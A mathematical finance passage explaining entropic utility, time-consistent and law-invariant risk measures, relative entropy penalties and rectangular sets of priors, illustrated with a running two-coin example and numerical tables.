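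The entropic value of a position does not depend on how often the agent revalues it. With γ = 0.07, the sum of 100 coin tosses from the last section is worth about −3.5 whether she values it once, after every ten tosses or after every toss. The value also stays near −3.5 when the same overall risk is split into ever smaller tosses, whereas under nested expected shortfall it would change.

The proof requires the same γ at both dates so that the outer exponential undoes the inner logarithm. Acciaio and Penner show that if γ falls over time, the utilities are rejection consistent. For example, with γ equal to log 4 today and log 2 tomorrow, X is worth 0.954 directly and 1.373 in two steps. If γ instead rises from log 2 to log 4, the direct value of 1.607 exceeds the two-step value of 1.176.

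On a rich enough tree, full consistency requires γ to be a single constant, so an agent who becomes more risk averse after bad news violates it. She could still build a consistent family by working backwards, with γ = log 2 for the first toss and γ = log 4 for the second. X would then be worth 1.176 at date 0, but it would be worth 1.607 if both coins landed at date 1, so its value would again depend on when the news arrives.

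### From the mean to the worst case

| γ | Value after heads | Value after tails | Value at date 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| → 0 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 1.801 | 5.220 | 3.365 |
| log 2 | 0.913 | 2.994 | 1.607 |
| 2 | 0.346 | 2.347 | 0.684 |
| → ∞ | 0 | 2 | 0 |

For small γ, expanding the exponential and the logarithm gives U(X) ≈ E[X] − (γ/2)Var(X), which tends to the mean as γ → 0. For large γ, let w be the worst payoff and p its probability. Then E[exp(−γX)] lies between p·exp(−γw) and exp(−γw), so U(X) lies between w and w + (1/γ) log(1/p), which tends to w as γ → ∞. The entropic family connects two of the consistent rules in the first section, the mean for both tosses and the worst case for both tosses.

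### Relative entropy as the penalty

The relative entropy of Q with respect to the true probability P is

H(Q|P) = Σ Q(ω) log( Q(ω)/P(ω) ),

summed over the states ω. It is never negative, and it is zero only if Q = P. Both facts follow from Jensen's inequality. The entropic utility is a variational utility whose penalty is relative entropy divided by γ:

U(X) = min over Q of { E_Q[X] + (1/γ) H(Q|P) }.

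To prove this, define a measure Q* by giving each state a weight proportional to P(ω)exp(−γX(ω)). The weights add up to E[exp(−γX)] = exp(−γU(X)), and dividing by this total gives

log( Q*(ω)/P(ω) ) = −γX(ω) + γU(X).

Solve this for X(ω), take the mean under an arbitrary Q and add (1/γ)H(Q|P). The result is

E_Q[X] + (1/γ) H(Q|P) = U(X) + (1/γ) H(Q|Q*).

The last term is nonnegative and equals zero only when Q = Q*, so the minimum is U(X) and Q* is the only measure that attains it. *Information on trajectories* (2026) gives the same identity for general measures. The formula also implies that the entropic utility is concave, which is hard to see from the logarithm.

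With γ = log 2, the weights are proportional to 2^(−X).

| State | X | 2^(−X) | Probability under P | Probability under Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 4 | 1/16 | 0.25 | 0.048 |
| HT | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.761 |
| TH | 10 | 1/1024 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| TT | 2 | 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.190 |

Under Q* the mean of X is 0.5784 and the penalty is 1.0282, for a total of 1.6066. The adversary could reduce the mean to 0 by making HT certain, but the penalty would then be 2, so the agent would be better off. Leaving the coins fair incurs no penalty and gives a total of 4. Economists apply the same penalty to consumption plans in multiplier preferences.

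### The penalty, toss by toss

The ratio Q(ω)/P(ω) is a product with one factor for each toss, so its logarithm is a sum. Taking the mean under Q gives the chain rule of relative entropy: H(Q|P) equals the relative entropy of the first toss plus the mean, under Q, of the relative entropy of the second toss given the first.

The table shows the rule applied to Q*. The penalties are relative entropies divided by log 2, so a measure under which a fair coin is certain to land on one side has penalty 1.

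| Coin | Distorted probability | Penalty | Chance under Q* that this toss happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First toss | heads 0.809 | 0.296 | 1 |
| Second toss, after heads | tails 0.941 | 0.677 | 0.809 |
| Second toss, after tails | tails 0.996 | 0.963 | 0.191 |

The expected penalty for the second toss, using the distorted probabilities of heads and tails, is 0.809·0.677 + 0.191·0.963 = 0.732. Adding 0.296 for the first toss gives a total of 1.028. Using the fair probabilities would give 0.820 for the second toss, and the total would be wrong.

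The chain rule is an instance of the cocycle property, by which the penalty over a long period equals the penalty over its first part plus the Q-expected penalty over the rest. Acciaio and Penner prove that a concave utility satisfying a continuity condition is time-consistent if and only if its smallest possible penalties have this property. The chain rule therefore gives a second proof that the entropic utility is time-consistent.

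Acciaio and Penner also show that, in a time-consistent family, a measure that is worst for X at date 0 remains worst at later dates. After heads, Q* gives X a mean of 4/17 ≈ 0.235, and adding the penalty of 0.677 gives 0.913, the entropic value at that node, so Q* is still the worst measure there. This fails for expected shortfall at α = 3/4. The worst measure at date 0 gives HH, HT and TT a probability of 1/3 each, which leaves the second coin fair after heads, but the worst measure once heads has come up gives tails a probability of 2/3.

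*A short characterization of relative entropy* (2017) proves that the chain rule, together with symmetry, a value of zero for identical measures and a mild regularity condition, determines relative entropy up to a constant factor. In the entropic utility, that factor is 1/γ. *Incomplete Stochastic Equilibria for Dynamic Monetary Utility* (Kardaras, Xing and Žitković, 2017) shows that when news arrives continuously, the sum over tosses becomes a quadratic penalty that accumulates over time.

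### The size of the position

The entropic utility is not coherent, because doubling X raises its value from 1.607 to only 1.907, rather than to 3.213. In general, the value of λX at risk aversion γ is λ times the value of X at risk aversion λγ, so doubling a position has the same effect on its value per unit as doubling the agent's risk aversion. In this example, the value of λX stays below 2 for every λ because the payoff is zero with probability ¼. The agent would therefore sell a million contracts on the same two coins for 2 dollars, although their mean payoff is 4 million dollars.

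Critics of proportional scaling still have a good case. Föllmer and Schied point out in *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints* that multiplying a position by a large factor may create an additional liquidity risk. Suppose the agent can buy X at a price of 1. With entropic utility, she accepts one contract, since X − 1 is worth 0.607, but refuses two, since 2(X − 1) is worth −0.093. With expected shortfall at α = 1/2, she values X − 1 at zero and so accepts any number of contracts, even a million, which together lose a million dollars with probability ¼. *Sensitivity to large losses and ρ-arbitrage* (2022) concludes that a regulator who uses a proportional rule cannot exclude such unlimited expansion in advance unless the rule is as strict as the worst case.

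The values of independent risks, by contrast, add up. Two contracts on separate pairs of coins are worth 3.213, twice the value of one, because the mean of a product of independent variables is the product of their means. Föllmer and Knispel note that the capital required per position therefore does not fall towards the expected loss as a portfolio takes on more independent positions. This is a serious drawback for insurers, whose business depends on pooling.

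A coherent alternative is the lowest mean over all measures Q with H(Q|P) at most some cap c. It scales in proportion to the position, and for a portfolio of n independent positions the capital per position approaches the expected loss at the rate 1/√n. But it is not time-consistent. If c is the relative entropy of Q*, which is 1.028·log 2, the direct value of X is 0.578. With the same cap at each node, the two-step value is 0, because fixing the outcome of a toss takes a relative entropy of only log 2, which is below c.

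### Choosing γ

Risk aversion γ is measured per dollar, so a user who switches from dollars to cents must divide it by 100. Its value is also hard to choose. Consider a fair coin toss in which the agent loses L or wins G. She accepts it if

½exp(γL) + ½exp(−γG) ≤ 1.

Once exp(γL) reaches 2, no prize is large enough. If γ = log 2, she therefore refuses every such bet that could cost her a dollar, even for a prize of a billion dollars. She would risk 1,000 dollars for some prize, however large, only if γ were below 0.0007, and she would then value X at more than 3.99, almost its mean. So no single value of γ can represent both marked caution about X and a willingness to take bets a thousand times larger.

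Her absolute risk aversion is the same at every level of wealth, so she would pay 0.913 for the gamble after heads whether she owned nothing else or a fortune. The objection that wealth should affect this price applies to every monetary utility.

The choice of γ can also change whether a position is acceptable. At a price of 1, X is acceptable with γ = log 2 but not with γ = 2, because it is then worth only 0.684. *Financial Resilience Evaluation* (2026) finds a similar effect when judging whether a position is improving or deteriorating. For small γ, the direction of the position's drift matters, but a sufficiently risk-averse investor regards any volatile position as deteriorating. For some heavy-tailed losses, such as lognormal ones, the value is minus infinity for every positive γ.

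A user who is unsure which γ to use can try several values, but each requires a separate backward pass through the tree. *Distributional Deep Hedging* (2026) describes this as the one limitation of the entropic recursion compared with its shortfall recursion, where a single pass covers every threshold.

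## Utilities that depend only on the payoff's distribution

A utility is law-invariant if its date-0 value depends only on the probability distribution of the final payoff. Expected shortfall, value at risk and entropic utility all have this property, which is convenient for a risk manager who has only a histogram of simulated outcomes. Entropic utility is also time-consistent, and Kupper and Schachermayer proved that, if information is rich enough, it is essentially the only utility with both properties. This is a drawback for an agent who wants both, because the parameter γ of entropic utility is hard to choose and the utility assigns no benefit to pooling independent risks.

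### The theorem

In a standard filtered probability space, each date brings a new number drawn uniformly from [0, 1], independent of all earlier ones. If a family of monetary utilities on this space is time-consistent and relevant, and U_0 is law-invariant, then there is a single γ in (−∞, ∞] such that U_t is the entropic utility with parameter γ at every date t. The case γ = 0 is the conditional mean, and γ = ∞ is the conditional worst case. The utilities are concave exactly when γ ≥ 0, and coherent exactly when γ is 0 or ∞.

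The theorem does not assume concavity, so it also allows negative γ, which describes a risk-seeking agent. With γ = −log 2, she values X at 8.03, about twice its mean. Relevance rules out only the limit γ = −∞, where she values every payoff at its best outcome. Law-invariant concave utilities are automatically relevant, so the relevance hypothesis is unnecessary for variational utilities. The only coherent utilities the theorem allows are the mean and the worst case.

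The space must contain many events of equal probability. Suppose the two coins in the running example landed heads with probability 0.6 on the first toss and 0.7 on the second. No two different events would then have the same probability, so no two different payoffs would have the same distribution, and every utility on that tree would be law-invariant.

### Two payoffs with one distribution

Let X′ pay 0 at HH, 10 at HT, 2 at TH and 4 at TT. With fair coins, X′ has the same distribution as X, since both pay 0, 2, 4 and 10 with probability ¼ each. But the first toss gives different information about them. For X, it decides between a gamble on 4 or 0 and a gamble on 10 or 2. For X′, it decides between a gamble on 0 or 10 and a gamble on 2 or 4.

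| Rule | Payoff | After heads | After tails | Date 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropic, γ = log 2 | X | 0.913 | 2.994 | 1.607 |
| Entropic, γ = log 2 | X′ | 0.999 | 2.678 | 1.607 |
| Nested expected shortfall, α = 3/4 | X | 1.333 | 4.667 | 2.444 |
| Nested expected shortfall, α = 3/4 | X′ | 3.333 | 2.667 | 2.889 |

The entropic rule averages the four numbers 2^(−X), and the order of averaging does not affect the result. Nested expected shortfall at α = 3/4 raises the probability of the worse branch at each toss from ½ to ⅔. For X, heads is the worse branch after the first toss, so the lowest payoff, 0, gets probability ⅔·⅔ = 4/9. For X′, the possible payoff of 10 makes heads the better branch, so the payoff of 0 gets only ⅓·⅔ = 2/9.

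### Why only the entropic family remains

Kupper and Schachermayer's proof begins with a payoff Y that is independent of everything known at date t, such as a bet on a later toss. Its date-t value, U_t(Y), must be the same at every node. Suppose U_t(Y) were below some number m on an event A, and at least m on another event A′ of the same probability, both known at date t. Consider two contracts to buy Y for m, one valid only if A happens and the other only if A′ does. Their payoffs, 1_A(Y − m) and 1_A′(Y − m), have the same distribution, so they have the same date-0 value. But by the recursion and relevance, the first contract has a negative date-0 value and the second a value of at least zero. This contradiction shows that U_t(Y) is a constant, and by the recursion this constant is U_0(Y).

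This already implies that the values of independent payoffs add up. If the agent learns X at date 1 and an independent Y at date 2, then U_0(X + Y) = U_0(X + U_1(Y)) = U_0(X) + U_0(Y). By law invariance, the same holds for any independent X and Y, regardless of when she learns them. An insurer therefore cannot avoid the pooling problem by replacing the exponential function with another function, because the problem follows from law invariance and time consistency together.

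In the second step, the agent wins or loses a small amount ε on a fair coin toss. Let η be the payment that makes this bet worth zero to her. Some entropic agent would ask for the same payment, and γ_ε is that agent's parameter. For instance, if ε = 0.1 and η is about 0.0035, then γ_ε is about log 2.

Let R be a random walk that starts at a number R_0. At each date, a new coin toss decides whether it moves by η + ε or η − ε. Each move has value zero whatever has happened so far, so today's value of tomorrow's position is today's position. Working backwards gives U_0(R_τ) = R_0 for every bounded stopping rule τ. The entropic agent with parameter γ_ε also values each move at zero, so exp(−γ_ε R) is a martingale.

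The last step, known as Skorokhod embedding, chooses a stopping rule that gives the walk the distribution of a given payoff. For example, the gamble at node H pays 4 or 0 with equal probability, and its entropic value is 0.913 if γ_ε is log 2. The walk starts at 0.913 and stops when it reaches 0 or 4. The drift η raises the probability of reaching 4 first from 0.913/4, or about 0.23, to ½, because the mean of 2^(−R) has to stay at 17/32. The stopped walk therefore has the distribution of the gamble, apart from a small overshoot, and its value is its starting point, 0.913. By law invariance, the gamble is worth 0.913 too.

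For payoffs with more than two values, one repeats the argument along a binary tree. Kupper and Schachermayer handle the overshoot by bracketing X between two stopped walks, one slightly better and one slightly worse, and letting ε shrink to zero along a sequence for which γ_ε converges. If the limit is infinite, U_0 is the worst case.

### Two periods are enough

The random walk needs many dates, but Beiglböck and colleagues prove the same theorem with only two periods and without assuming concavity or continuity. Their proof also starts from the constant value of independent payoffs. They then show that one can replace any part of a lottery by its certainty equivalent without changing the value of the whole. If M(a, b) denotes the value of a fair toss between a and b, then in the running example

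M(M(4, 0), M(10, 2)) = M(M(0, 10), M(2, 4)),

because the two sides are the two-step values of X and X′. For nested expected shortfall at α = 3/4 the left side is 2.444 and the right side 2.889, so that rule cannot be law-invariant.

A classical theorem on means then implies that, apart from the worst case, the rule must be a certainty equivalent u⁻¹(E[u(X)]) for some continuous, increasing function u. By translation invariance, u(x + m) = a(m)u(x) + b(m) for each amount m, where a(m) and b(m) do not depend on x. Adding m and then n is the same as adding m + n, so a(m + n) = a(m)a(n), and a(m) is either constantly 1 or an exponential function of m. The function u is linear in the first case and exponential in the second. Unlike the argument from absolute risk aversion, this derivation does not assume that u is smooth.

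If there are more than two periods, we can merge all the dates after the first into a single date and apply the two-period result. Two periods are therefore enough to restrict the utility to a single parameter γ.

### Means, premiums and expected utility

The theorem on means dates from the early 1930s, when Mitio Nagumo, Andrey Kolmogorov and Bruno de Finetti asked which ways of averaging numbers have the form φ⁻¹ of the arithmetic mean of φ(x_1), …, φ(x_n), as the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means do. The key condition is that replacing some of the numbers by their own mean leaves the overall mean unchanged. The median violates this condition. For example, the median of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 is 2, but replacing each of 2, 3 and 10 by their median, 3, raises the overall median to 3. Muliere and Parmigiani (1993), in *Utility and Means in the 1930s*, relate these results to the expected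 utility theories of Frank Ramsey and of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern.

Kupper and Schachermayer carry the theorem on means over to a setting with dates. In another theorem of the same paper, they drop translation invariance and consider a rule c_0 that values every sure amount at itself. They assume that c_0 is law-invariant, time-consistent and continuous, and that any improvement in any event of positive probability raises it. They add a mild condition, that a bet to win or lose ε lowers the value if the chance of winning is small enough. These conditions hold exactly when

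c_0(X) = u⁻¹(E[u(X)])

for a continuous, strictly increasing u, and the later values are the corresponding conditional certainty equivalents. The agent with square-root utility is an example, and she values both X and X′ at about 2.70.

Law invariance and time consistency alone therefore lead to expected utility, and translation invariance only narrows u to the exponential and linear functions. Under expected utility, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery never changes their ranking. Expected shortfall lacks this property, which economists call the independence axiom, so the theorem excludes it.

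Insurance mathematicians reached a similar conclusion earlier. A premium principle is iterative if pricing a risk directly gives the same premium as first working out what the insurer would charge after learning some further fact, then pricing that uncertain premium. In 1974 Hans Gerber studied premiums that leave the insurer's expected utility unchanged. *A Note on Iterative Premium Calculation Principles* (Goovaerts and De Vylder, 1979) restates his result that such a premium is iterative only if the utility function is linear or exponential, and extends it to a wider class of premiums. Gerber also obtained the formula u⁻¹(E[u(X)]) for law-invariant premiums, but he required consistency for every fact the insurer might learn, whereas Kupper and Schachermayer require it only for the facts that arrive along one filtration.

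### Distributions that include the timing of news

A law-invariant utility assigns the same value to a payoff decided by one coin toss and a payoff with the same distribution that builds up from thousands of small bets. Beiglböck and colleagues attribute the theorem's strength to the fact that this value does not depend on when uncertainty resolves. They propose a weaker condition, adapted law invariance, which compares payoffs by both their distribution and how information about them arrives.

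With two periods, the adapted law of a payoff is the distribution, seen from date 0, of its conditional distribution at date 1. The adapted law of X gives probability ½ to a fair gamble on 4 or 0 and probability ½ to a fair gamble on 10 or 2. The adapted law of X′ is a distribution over two other gambles, so an adapted-law-invariant utility may value X and X′ differently. A contract that pays 10 or 2 after heads and 4 or 0 after tails only swaps the labels in X, so it has the same adapted law and must have the same value. With more dates, one repeats the construction backward in time, taking at each date the conditional distribution of the object found at the next date.

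For relevant, time-consistent utilities that satisfy a continuity condition, Beiglböck and colleagues prove that adapted law invariance holds exactly when every step has the form

U_t(X) = v_t(distribution of U_{t+1}(X) given F_t),

where v_t is a law-invariant monetary utility for a single period. The functions v_t may differ between dates but not between nodes at the same date. An agent who uses expected shortfall at α = 3/4 after heads and at α = 1/2 after tails is time-consistent, but she violates adapted law invariance, because exchanging the two branches of a payoff can change her valuation.

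The proof that v_t is the same at every node uses such exchanges. Rearranging the date-t nodes without disturbing the flow of information leaves adapted laws, and hence U_0, unchanged. Since U_0 determines U_t, a new gamble independent of the past must have the same value at every node. That value defines v_t for the gamble's distribution.

In the coherent case the one-step rules have an explicit form. Shigeo Kusuoka showed in 2001 that, over a single period, every coherent law-invariant utility with the continuity condition is a worst case over weighted averages of expected shortfalls. The dynamic version nests his formula:

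U_t(X) = min over ν in M_t of ∫ ES_α(U_{t+1}(X) | F_t) ν(dα).

Each ν in the set M_t distributes weight over the levels α from 0 (the worst case) to 1 (the mean). If M_t contains only one ν, and that ν puts all its weight on one level, the result is nested expected shortfall. If ν instead puts half its weight on the mean and half on the worst case, a fair toss is worth ¾ of its lower payoff plus ¼ of its higher one. X is then worth 1 after heads, 4 after tails and 1.75 at date 0, while X′ is worth 2.5 throughout. In general, no single Kusuoka formula applied to the final distribution can reproduce these date-0 values.

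### News that arrives continuously

Bensaid, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2026) show in *Law-invariant BSDEs and dynamic risk measures* that continuous time allows no more freedom, even though an agent can adjust her caution from moment to moment. They study news that comes from a Brownian motion, the continuous counterpart of a random walk. A function g, the generator, gives the amount per unit of time that the agent deducts for the volatility z of her position. *g-Expectation of Distributions* (2022) had found a large class of generators that make the value law-invariant, and Bensaid and colleagues determine which conditions are necessary.

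For concave, translation-invariant utilities, and under some technical assumptions, the generator must be g(z) = β|z|² with a constant β ≥ 0. This is entropic utility with γ = 2β. The square comes from a scaling property of Brownian motion. A position that is twice as volatile for one hour has the same distribution of gains as the original position held for four hours, so law invariance requires the hourly deduction to quadruple when volatility doubles. A deduction proportional to |z| would only double. The constant β cannot vary over time because an hour of the same volatility produces the same distribution whenever it occurs.

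As a corollary, a utility-based shortfall risk measure with a convex, strictly increasing loss function is time-consistent only if that function is linear or exponential. The rule that requires expected gains of at least twice expected losses is therefore not time-consistent, as the running example showed, because its loss function has a kink at zero. Bensaid and colleagues drop translation invariance and find a larger family, in which the value is a certainty equivalent whose utility function may change over time in a predetermined way.

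### Who has reason to want law invariance

One argument for law invariance, made by Beiglböck and colleagues, is that observations of a payoff can reveal its distribution but never the abstract states behind it. Law invariance also lets a bank supervisor require the same capital from any two banks that face the same distribution of losses. Under adapted law invariance, the supervisor would also need to know how each bank's conditional distributions might change at every future date, which is much harder to estimate. A bank could also alter its capital requirement by changing when it collects or discloses information.

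The effect of timing can also be hard to defend. Under nested expected shortfall, learning about X gradually lowers its capital requirement at α = 3/4 but raises it at α = 1/2. A supervisor who mainly approves or refuses positions therefore seems better off keeping ordinary law invariance and accepting Weber's weaker consistency conditions, which let her choose among loss functions.

A firm that may need new funds before a position matures has a better reason to care about timing. But nested expected shortfall with a constant α only distinguishes gradual news from sudden news. It gives a payoff of 4 or 0 that depends on a single toss the same value whichever toss that is. To penalise late news, the firm needs a stricter rule for later dates. If it uses the mean for the first toss and the worst case for the second, the payoff is worth 2 when the first toss decides it and 0 when the second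 does. This difference in value is compatible with adapted law invariance but not with ordinary law invariance.

An investor who plans over several stages usually approximates the market by a tree of scenarios, and under a nested rule the tree has to reproduce how information arrives over time as well as the final distribution. *Martingale Characterizations of Risk-Averse Stochastic Optimization Problems* (2018) shows that nested risk functionals are continuous in the nested distance, which measures how far apart two processes are, taking their information into account. It also gives an explicit bound on the error. Closeness in the final distribution alone gives no such bound, since X and X′ have identical distributions but different nested values.

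In a financial market, even adapted law invariance can be too strong. *Representation Results for Law Invariant Recursive Dynamic Deviation Measures and Risk Sharing* notes that the value of a payoff often depends on the state of the whole economy. Suppose that heads means a recession, in which money is scarce, and that market prices give heads a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.5. X then costs 0.6·2 + 0.4·6 = 3.6, while the contract with the two branches swapped costs 4.4. The pricing rule is translation-invariant and time-consistent, but it gives different prices to two contracts with the same adapted law.

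The same paper considers law invariance convenient for measures of spread, and it proves a result similar to Kupper and Schachermayer's. The paper requires the spread of a payoff to equal the expected spread that remains tomorrow plus the spread of tomorrow's conditional mean. Under its other axioms, the only law-invariant measures with this property are positive multiples of the variance. The two parts of the variance are 10 and 4 for X, and 13 and 1 for X′, so both payoffs have a variance of 14.

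In *Consistency issues in finance*, Berton (2025) drops law invariance and examines what remains of the certainty-equivalent formula. He requires a consistent conditional value given any partial information, not only along one filtration. Such values exist exactly when the agent obeys Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, under which she prefers one payoff to another overall if she prefers it both when an event happens and when it does not. Under regularity conditions, the values are again certainty equivalents, but the utility function may depend on the state, so a dollar can count for more in a recession than in a boom.

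## Worst-case expectation over a set of probabilities

To use a law-invariant utility, an agent must know the distribution of the payoff. If she knows only that the true probabilities belong to some set S, she can use a coherent utility and value each payoff at its lowest mean over S. If S is closed and convex, it is the only such set that gives this utility, and one can recover it from the acceptance set as the set of measures under which every acceptable payoff has a non-negative mean.

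Economists call the corresponding preferences multiple-priors or maxmin preferences. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, derive them from axioms on how an agent ranks payoffs. Under uncertainty aversion, a mixture of two equally good payoffs is at least as good as either. Under certainty independence, which is the new axiom, mixing each of two payoffs with the same sure amount never changes their ranking. The classical independence axiom requires this for mixtures with any third payoff, but an uncertain third payoff can hedge one of the two and not the other. A sure amount hedges neither. Together with standard conditions such as monotonicity and continuity, these axioms hold exactly when the agent ranks payoffs by the lowest value of E_Q[u(X)] over a closed convex set of measures Q. With u(x) = x, this lowest value is a coherent utility.

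### One coin tossed twice

Suppose both tosses use the same coin, whose chance of heads, p, is unknown but lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Given p, the tosses are independent. Let D be a bet that pays 100 if the tosses differ.

At date 0, the probability that D will pay is 2p(1−p). Its lowest value is 0.48, at p = 0.4 and p = 0.6, so D is worth 48. After the first toss, D pays only if the second toss differs from the first. The lowest probability of that is 0.4 whether the first toss was heads or tails, so D is worth 40 at date 1 in either case. An agent who owns D refuses to exchange it for a sure 45 today, although she knows that she will prefer the 45 tomorrow.

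The bias of the coin hardly matters at date 0, because it makes one result more likely and the other less likely. The probability that the tosses differ lies between 0.48 and 0.50. After the first toss, only one is left, and the range widens to between 0.40 and 0.60, which statisticians call dilation. The adversary at date 0 has to choose one coin for both tosses, but at date 1 the worst coin depends on the first result: p = 0.6 after heads and p = 0.4 after tails.

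(S also contains mixtures of these coins, because it is convex. They change none of the values, since a mixture's chance of heads on any toss, given what has happened, is an average of values of p between 0.4 and 0.6.)

The date-1 values come from applying Bayes' rule to each measure separately, but another updating rule would not remove the inconsistency. As the first section showed, the only candidate for the value of X after heads is the highest price m at which the agent would agree today to buy X if heads comes up. She accepts that contract if Q(H)(E_Q[X | H] − m) ≥ 0 for every Q in S, so the highest price is the lowest conditional mean over Q in S, which is the value Bayes' rule gives.

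### Rectangular sets

Three numbers describe a measure on the two-coin tree: the chance of heads on the first toss, on the second toss after heads, and on the second toss after tails. If both tosses use the same coin, with chance p of heads, all three numbers equal p. The measures for p between 0.4 and 0.6 therefore form the main diagonal of the cube [0.4, 0.6]³.

Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, call a set rectangular if its members can be cut at the nodes and recombined without leaving the set. On this tree, it means that for any three members Q, Q′ and Q″ the set also contains

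Q(H)·Q′(· | H) + Q(T)·Q″(· | T),

which takes the first toss from Q, the second toss after heads from Q′ and the second toss after tails from Q″. The whole cube is rectangular, but the set of common coins and their mixtures is not. With more dates, the same condition applies at every node.

The set behind expected shortfall at α = 1/2 also fails. One member makes heads certain on the first toss, and another makes tails certain on the second. Combining them gives HT a probability of 1, above the limit of 1/2.

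In finance the condition is known as multiplicative stability, or m-stability. Delbaen (2003), in *The Structure of m–Stable Sets*, formulates it with densities so that it also covers infinite spaces and continuous time. Let Z_t be the density of Q relative to a reference measure P, given what is known at date t, and let Z⁰_t be the density of a second member Q⁰. The set is m-stable if, for any such pair with Q equivalent to P and any stopping time τ, it also contains the measure with final density

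Z⁰_τ · Z_T / Z_τ.

This measure follows Q⁰ until τ and Q afterwards. Suppose P is the fair coin, Q⁰ the coin with p = 0.6 and Q the coin with p = 0.4, and the switch comes after the first toss. The density at HH is 1.2·0.8 = 0.96, so HH has probability 0.24, or 0.6·0.4. Since τ is a stopping time, the switch can also occur after heads but not after tails, so repeated switches produce every combination that rectangularity requires. Delbaen notes that his condition is equivalent to rectangularity and to time consistency. His leading example is the set of risk-neutral measures of an arbitrage-free market.

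### Why the condition is equivalent to time consistency

Let S be closed and convex, and let every measure in it give both date-1 nodes positive probability. Let R be the set of all combinations of three members of S. R contains S because combining a measure with itself leaves it unchanged, so S is rectangular exactly when R = S.

If the agent updates each measure by Bayes' rule, the two-step value U_0(U_1(X)) is

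min over Q of { Q(H) · min over Q′ of E_Q′[X | H] + Q(T) · min over Q″ of E_Q″[X | T] }.

The weights Q(H) and Q(T) are positive, so one can combine the three minima into one. The two-step value is therefore the lowest mean of X over R, while the direct value is the lowest mean over S. If R = S, the two values are equal for every X, and the utilities are time-consistent.

Conversely, suppose that R contains a measure Q* outside S. Since S is closed and convex, the separating hyperplane theorem gives a payoff X with a lower mean under Q* than under any measure in S. The two-step value of X is then below its direct value, so the utilities are not time-consistent. For the common coin, D is such a payoff. The second toss can have a 0.6 chance of heads after heads and a 0.4 chance after tails, and then the tosses differ with probability only 0.4.

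The proof also shows that the two-step value never exceeds the direct one when the date-1 values come from Bayes' rule. *Multi-currency reserving for coherent risk measures* (2017) states the corresponding result for reserves, that setting capital step by step requires at least as much as setting it directly. The usual date-1 expected shortfall does not come from Bayes' rule, which is why its two-step value could exceed the direct one in the six-state example.

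Epstein and Schneider prove a stronger theorem that does not assume Bayes' rule. If preferences at every node satisfy the multiple-priors axioms and no event is negligible, then the preferences are dynamically consistent if and only if the set of probabilities is rectangular and the agent updates each measure in it by Bayes' rule. Economists had not agreed on how to update a set of probabilities, and under these conditions dynamic consistency requires this rule. Rectangularity is the special case of the cocycle property in which every penalty is zero or infinite.

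### What it costs to enlarge the set

Every set of probabilities has a smallest rectangular set containing it, made up of all combinations of the one-step probabilities that the original set allows at each node. For the common coin, this rectangular set is the whole cube. Using it leaves the date-1 values unchanged and lowers the date-0 values to the two-step values.

| Payoff | After heads | After tails | Date 0, common coin | Date 0, rectangular set |
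|---|---|---|---|---|
| D: 100 if the tosses differ | 40 | 40 | 48 | 40 |
| 100 if the tosses match | 40 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| X | 1.6 | 5.2 | 3.76 | 3.04 |

The agent now prefers a sure 45 to D at both dates. For X, the worst coin common to both tosses has p = 0.4. This lowers the mean after either result of the first toss, but also makes tails, the better branch, more likely on the first toss. With the rectangular set, the adversary can use 0.6 for the first toss and 0.4 for the second, which gives 0.6·1.6 + 0.4·5.2 = 3.04.

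To be consistent, the agent gives up her knowledge that there is only one coin. The larger, rectangular set allows for a coin that changes between tosses, and even for one whose bias depends on the first result. With this set, she would give up the bet on matching tosses for a sure 45, even though any single coin, fair or not, gives two matching results at least half the time, because p² + (1−p)² ≥ ½.

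Epstein and Schneider give a starker example, with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green. The agent believes that the chance of blue lies between 1/6 and 1/2, and at date 1 she will learn whether the ball drawn is green. A bet that pays 100 on blue or green wins with a known probability of 2/3, so at date 0 it is worth 66.7, while the same bet on red or green is worth 50. If she learns that the ball is not green, however, the bet on blue or green is worth only 33.3 and the bet on red or green is worth 40. Making the set rectangular removes this reversal, but it lowers the date-0 value of the bet on blue or green to 44.4 and leaves the other at 50, so the agent now ranks a bet with known odds below an ambiguous one.

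Epstein and Schneider conclude that dynamic consistency is problematic in some settings. They also argue that the larger, rectangular set represents the agent's beliefs together with her habit of reasoning backwards from later choices, so it should not be read as a list of the laws she thinks possible. On their view she may believe in a single coin, so her beliefs need not be odd, but she still undervalues the matching bet.

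The problem comes from bets whose outcome depends on several steps together. If the agent forms her beliefs one step at a time, rectangularity does not restrict her, since she can freely choose the set of one-step probabilities at each node. The cube is an example of what Epstein and Schneider call an ambiguous random walk, in which the chance of an upward move lies in a fixed interval at every step. This suits a market whose conditions may change from day to day. The interval can also depend on the past, for instance by widening after a surprise.

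Rectangularity also depends on the order in which information arrives. If both tosses become known together at date 1, there is nothing to recombine, so the common-coin set is rectangular and D is worth 48 without inconsistency.

### Keeping the smaller set

An agent who is sure there is one coin can keep her date-0 values if she gives up something else. Suppose she owns D and may exchange it for 45 after the first toss. Her best plan at date 0 is to keep D, which she values at 48.

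*Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) lets her stick to this plan by making the update depend on it. After heads, she applies Bayes' rule only to some of the measures, chosen so that the planned action remains optimal. Keeping D is optimal under a measure if the chance of tails is at least 0.45. The largest set that the rule allows therefore contains chances of heads from 0.4 to 0.55, rather than from 0.4 to 0.6. D is then worth 45, so she has no reason to exchange it. If the offer had been 47, the upper limit would have been 0.53.

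Her beliefs after heads thus depend on an offer that has nothing to do with the coin. The rule also violates locality. In the urn example, suppose the agent learns that the ball is not green and has to choose between red and blue. She follows her original plan, which was to bet on blue if green would have paid her 100 and on red if green would have paid nothing, although the two situations now offer identical payoffs. Hanany and Klibanoff accept this in order to combine dynamic consistency with Ellsberg's typical choices, which are those of the agent with the smaller set.

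They require consistency only for the plan the agent has chosen, and they prove that no rule of their kind can in general preserve the date-0 ranking of all feasible plans that differ only after the news. So the method does not produce a time-consistent family in the sense used here, where U_1(X) depends only on the payoff and the node. Their later paper, *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (2009), extends the approach to variational preferences, and *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom, 2011) supplies algorithms for it.

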